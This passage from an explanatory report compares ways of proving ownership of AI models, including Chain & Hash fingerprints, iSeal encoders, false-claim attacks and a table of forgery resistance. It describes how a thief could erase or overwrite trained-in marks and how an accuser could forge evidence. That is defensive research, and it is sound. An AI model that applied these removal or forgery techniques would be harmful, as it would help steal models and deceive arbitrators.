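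The researchers tested this on image classifiers. *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, a set of slides by Szyller, Zhang and colleagues on the same work, compares the results with three possible thresholds for proving theft. The most realistic threshold is halfway between the usual scores of independent models and those of stolen copies. All 28 false claims exceeded that threshold, and 27 exceeded the strictest one. Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, gave the accuser's expected labels for 68.4% of the images in a test where the strictest threshold was 59%.

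The accuser in these experiments had training data similar to the victim's, and the experiments don't show how often such claims would succeed against language models. But a dishonest accuser could use the same approach with secret replies. The scalable scheme's calculation allowed at most a one-in-three chance of an accidental match, but it assumed that the owner picked each reply at random from three options. If the accuser instead picked the option that other models are most likely to give, the calculation would no longer hold.

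The accuser therefore has to prove that it followed the prescribed procedure. It could give a cryptographic proof that it ran the right computation, but producing one takes a lot of computation because the proof must cover the model's training. The proof also doesn't cover the accuser's initial choice of inputs for a trained-in mark.

Alternatively, the judge could train several independent models and reject any evidence that would also count against them. Szyller and colleagues consider this effective for every scheme they studied. The method needs suitable training data and a lot of computation, though the judge could reuse the models in later disputes. An accuser might keep submitting new evidence until some of it passed, so each attempt would have to be expensive. The judge could also generate the questions itself so that the accuser couldn't choose them, but this doesn't work for every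 scheme.

### Letting a hash choose the replies

Chain & Hash takes part of that choice away from the owner more cheaply. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe it as follows:

1. The owner writes a list of questions, usually ten, and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, it computes a hash of that question together with both complete lists.
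3. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the reply.
4. The owner trains the model to give the selected replies.
5. In a dispute, the owner reveals the lists. The judge recomputes the hashes and puts the questions to the suspect model.

If the hash of the third question ends in 17, its reply is number 17 on the list, and the owner can't choose a different one. Changing a word in any of the ten questions would change the hashes of all ten, so an accuser can't adjust one question at a time until each reply fits the suspect model.

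The judge accepts the claim if at least two of the ten replies match. In the researchers' tests, models without the mark had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a selected reply. If replies are independent, an unmarked model with exactly that chance would pass about 4.5 times in 100,000, while a marked model that gives each reply 90% of the time would pass more than 99.99% of the time.

That false-match rate applies to a single pair of lists. An accuser who privately tried 20,000 pairs against a suspect model would expect about one to succeed by luck. The researchers' much stronger guarantee, a chance of at most 1 in 256¹⁰, is for guessing all ten replies, but the judge doesn't require all ten to match. The judge could require the accuser to have committed to the lists before the suspect model's release, so that the accuser couldn't have tried them on it first. Requiring three matches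 would also reduce the chance to about one in eight million per attempt, but would make the mark easier to remove. When GPT-4o reworded every reply from a marked model, exactly two of ten still matched, too few to pass a three-match test.

The mark survived milder changes better. Quantisation weakened it by less than 2.5%. But system prompts, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, could erase it completely unless the owner had included varied system prompts in the training. With that training, the model gave the right reply to questions made of random tokens more than 99% of the time, and to natural-looking questions 82.8% of the time on average.

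A thief could train their own Chain & Hash mark into a stolen model, which would then carry both marks. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by checking the earliest public version, which should contain only the real owner's mark. If the owner never published the model, they would need another trustworthy record of the date, such as a cryptographic commitment.

### Keeping the secret outside the model

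As with other secret-response marks, proving a claim with Chain & Hash reveals the questions to the thief, who can then train the model to forget them. *iSeal* keeps the secret in an *encoder*, a small neural network that turns readable text into a scrambled string. The procedure involves a registration authority and a judge:

1. The authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, uses it to set the encoder's weights, and assigns the owner a set of ordinary texts.
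2. The encoder scrambles the texts, and the owner trains the model to unscramble them. The expected replies include an error-correcting code, so that they remain readable if a thief damages part of them.
3. In a dispute, the judge picks one of the texts, scrambles it with the encoder and sends the result to the suspect endpoint.
4. The judge corrects errors in the reply and compares it with the original text. If they are similar enough, the judge concludes that the model is a stolen copy.

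The accuser doesn't choose the key, the texts or the question, so it has little chance to prepare false evidence. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a model trained with one key shouldn't be able to unscramble text produced with another. Xiong and colleagues tested this on 11 marked models with random strings, an encoder with a random key and an encoder whose key was almost right, and none of these triggered the mark.

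With the right key, the reported success rate was 100% on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The mark survived deleting words from the replies, replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing whole replies. It also survived attempts to make the model forget a question-and-reply pair that the thief had learned in an earlier dispute. The effect on ordinary performance ranged from slight to substantial. The average score on a set of language tests fell from 60% to 59% for Llama 2 13B, but from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B.

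The scheme assumes that the authority and the judge are honest. Either could leak the encoder to a thief, who could then recognise the questions or try to train the mark away. The authority would also need to compare registration dates, because a thief could register a stolen model and train a second key into it. The scrambled questions don't look like normal requests, so a host might refuse to answer them. Xiong and colleagues prove that a few examples reveal nothing useful about the key, but only for a simplified, linear encoder. They extend the proofs to other encoders by approximation.

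### What is proved and what is only unbroken

None of these defences stops a dishonest person who already holds the secret. For instance, a provider can use its watermarking key to mark any text it likes. The table compares how well each kind of signature resists forgery by people without the secret. The rows on the ellipse and ranking signatures draw on hardness results from Finlayson and colleagues.

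| Signature | Who could forge it | What researchers have proved | What is only unbroken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in text or behaviour | A host that prepares a substitute for the audit | Nothing that prevents forgery | Nothing for the audits that substitutes have already passed |
| Ellipse | Anyone who has the final layer or can afford to recover the ellipse | Nothing that rules out a faster method | Recovering a large model's ellipse, or faking one output |
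| Ranking | Anyone who has the final layer | Reconstructing a layer from its rankings is NP-hard in the worst case | Reconstructing a typical trained layer, or faking one output |
| Robust watermark alone | Anyone who lightly edits a marked text | Nothing that prevents such edits | Nothing, because the test accepts light edits by design |
| Robust and fragile watermarks | Someone who edits only the last few words | Nothing that prevents forgery | Restoring the fragile mark after an earlier edit |
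| Watermark with robust signatures | The holder of the signing key | Nobody else can efficiently mark a text far from every genuine output | The cryptographic assumptions behind the proof |
| Chain & Hash | An accuser who can try many lists against the suspect model | Guessing all ten replies has a negligible chance of success if the hash function is secure | The security of the hash function |
| iSeal | Anyone who obtains the owner's encoder | For a linear encoder, a small change to the key changes more than half of the scrambled text | Triggering the mark without the right key |
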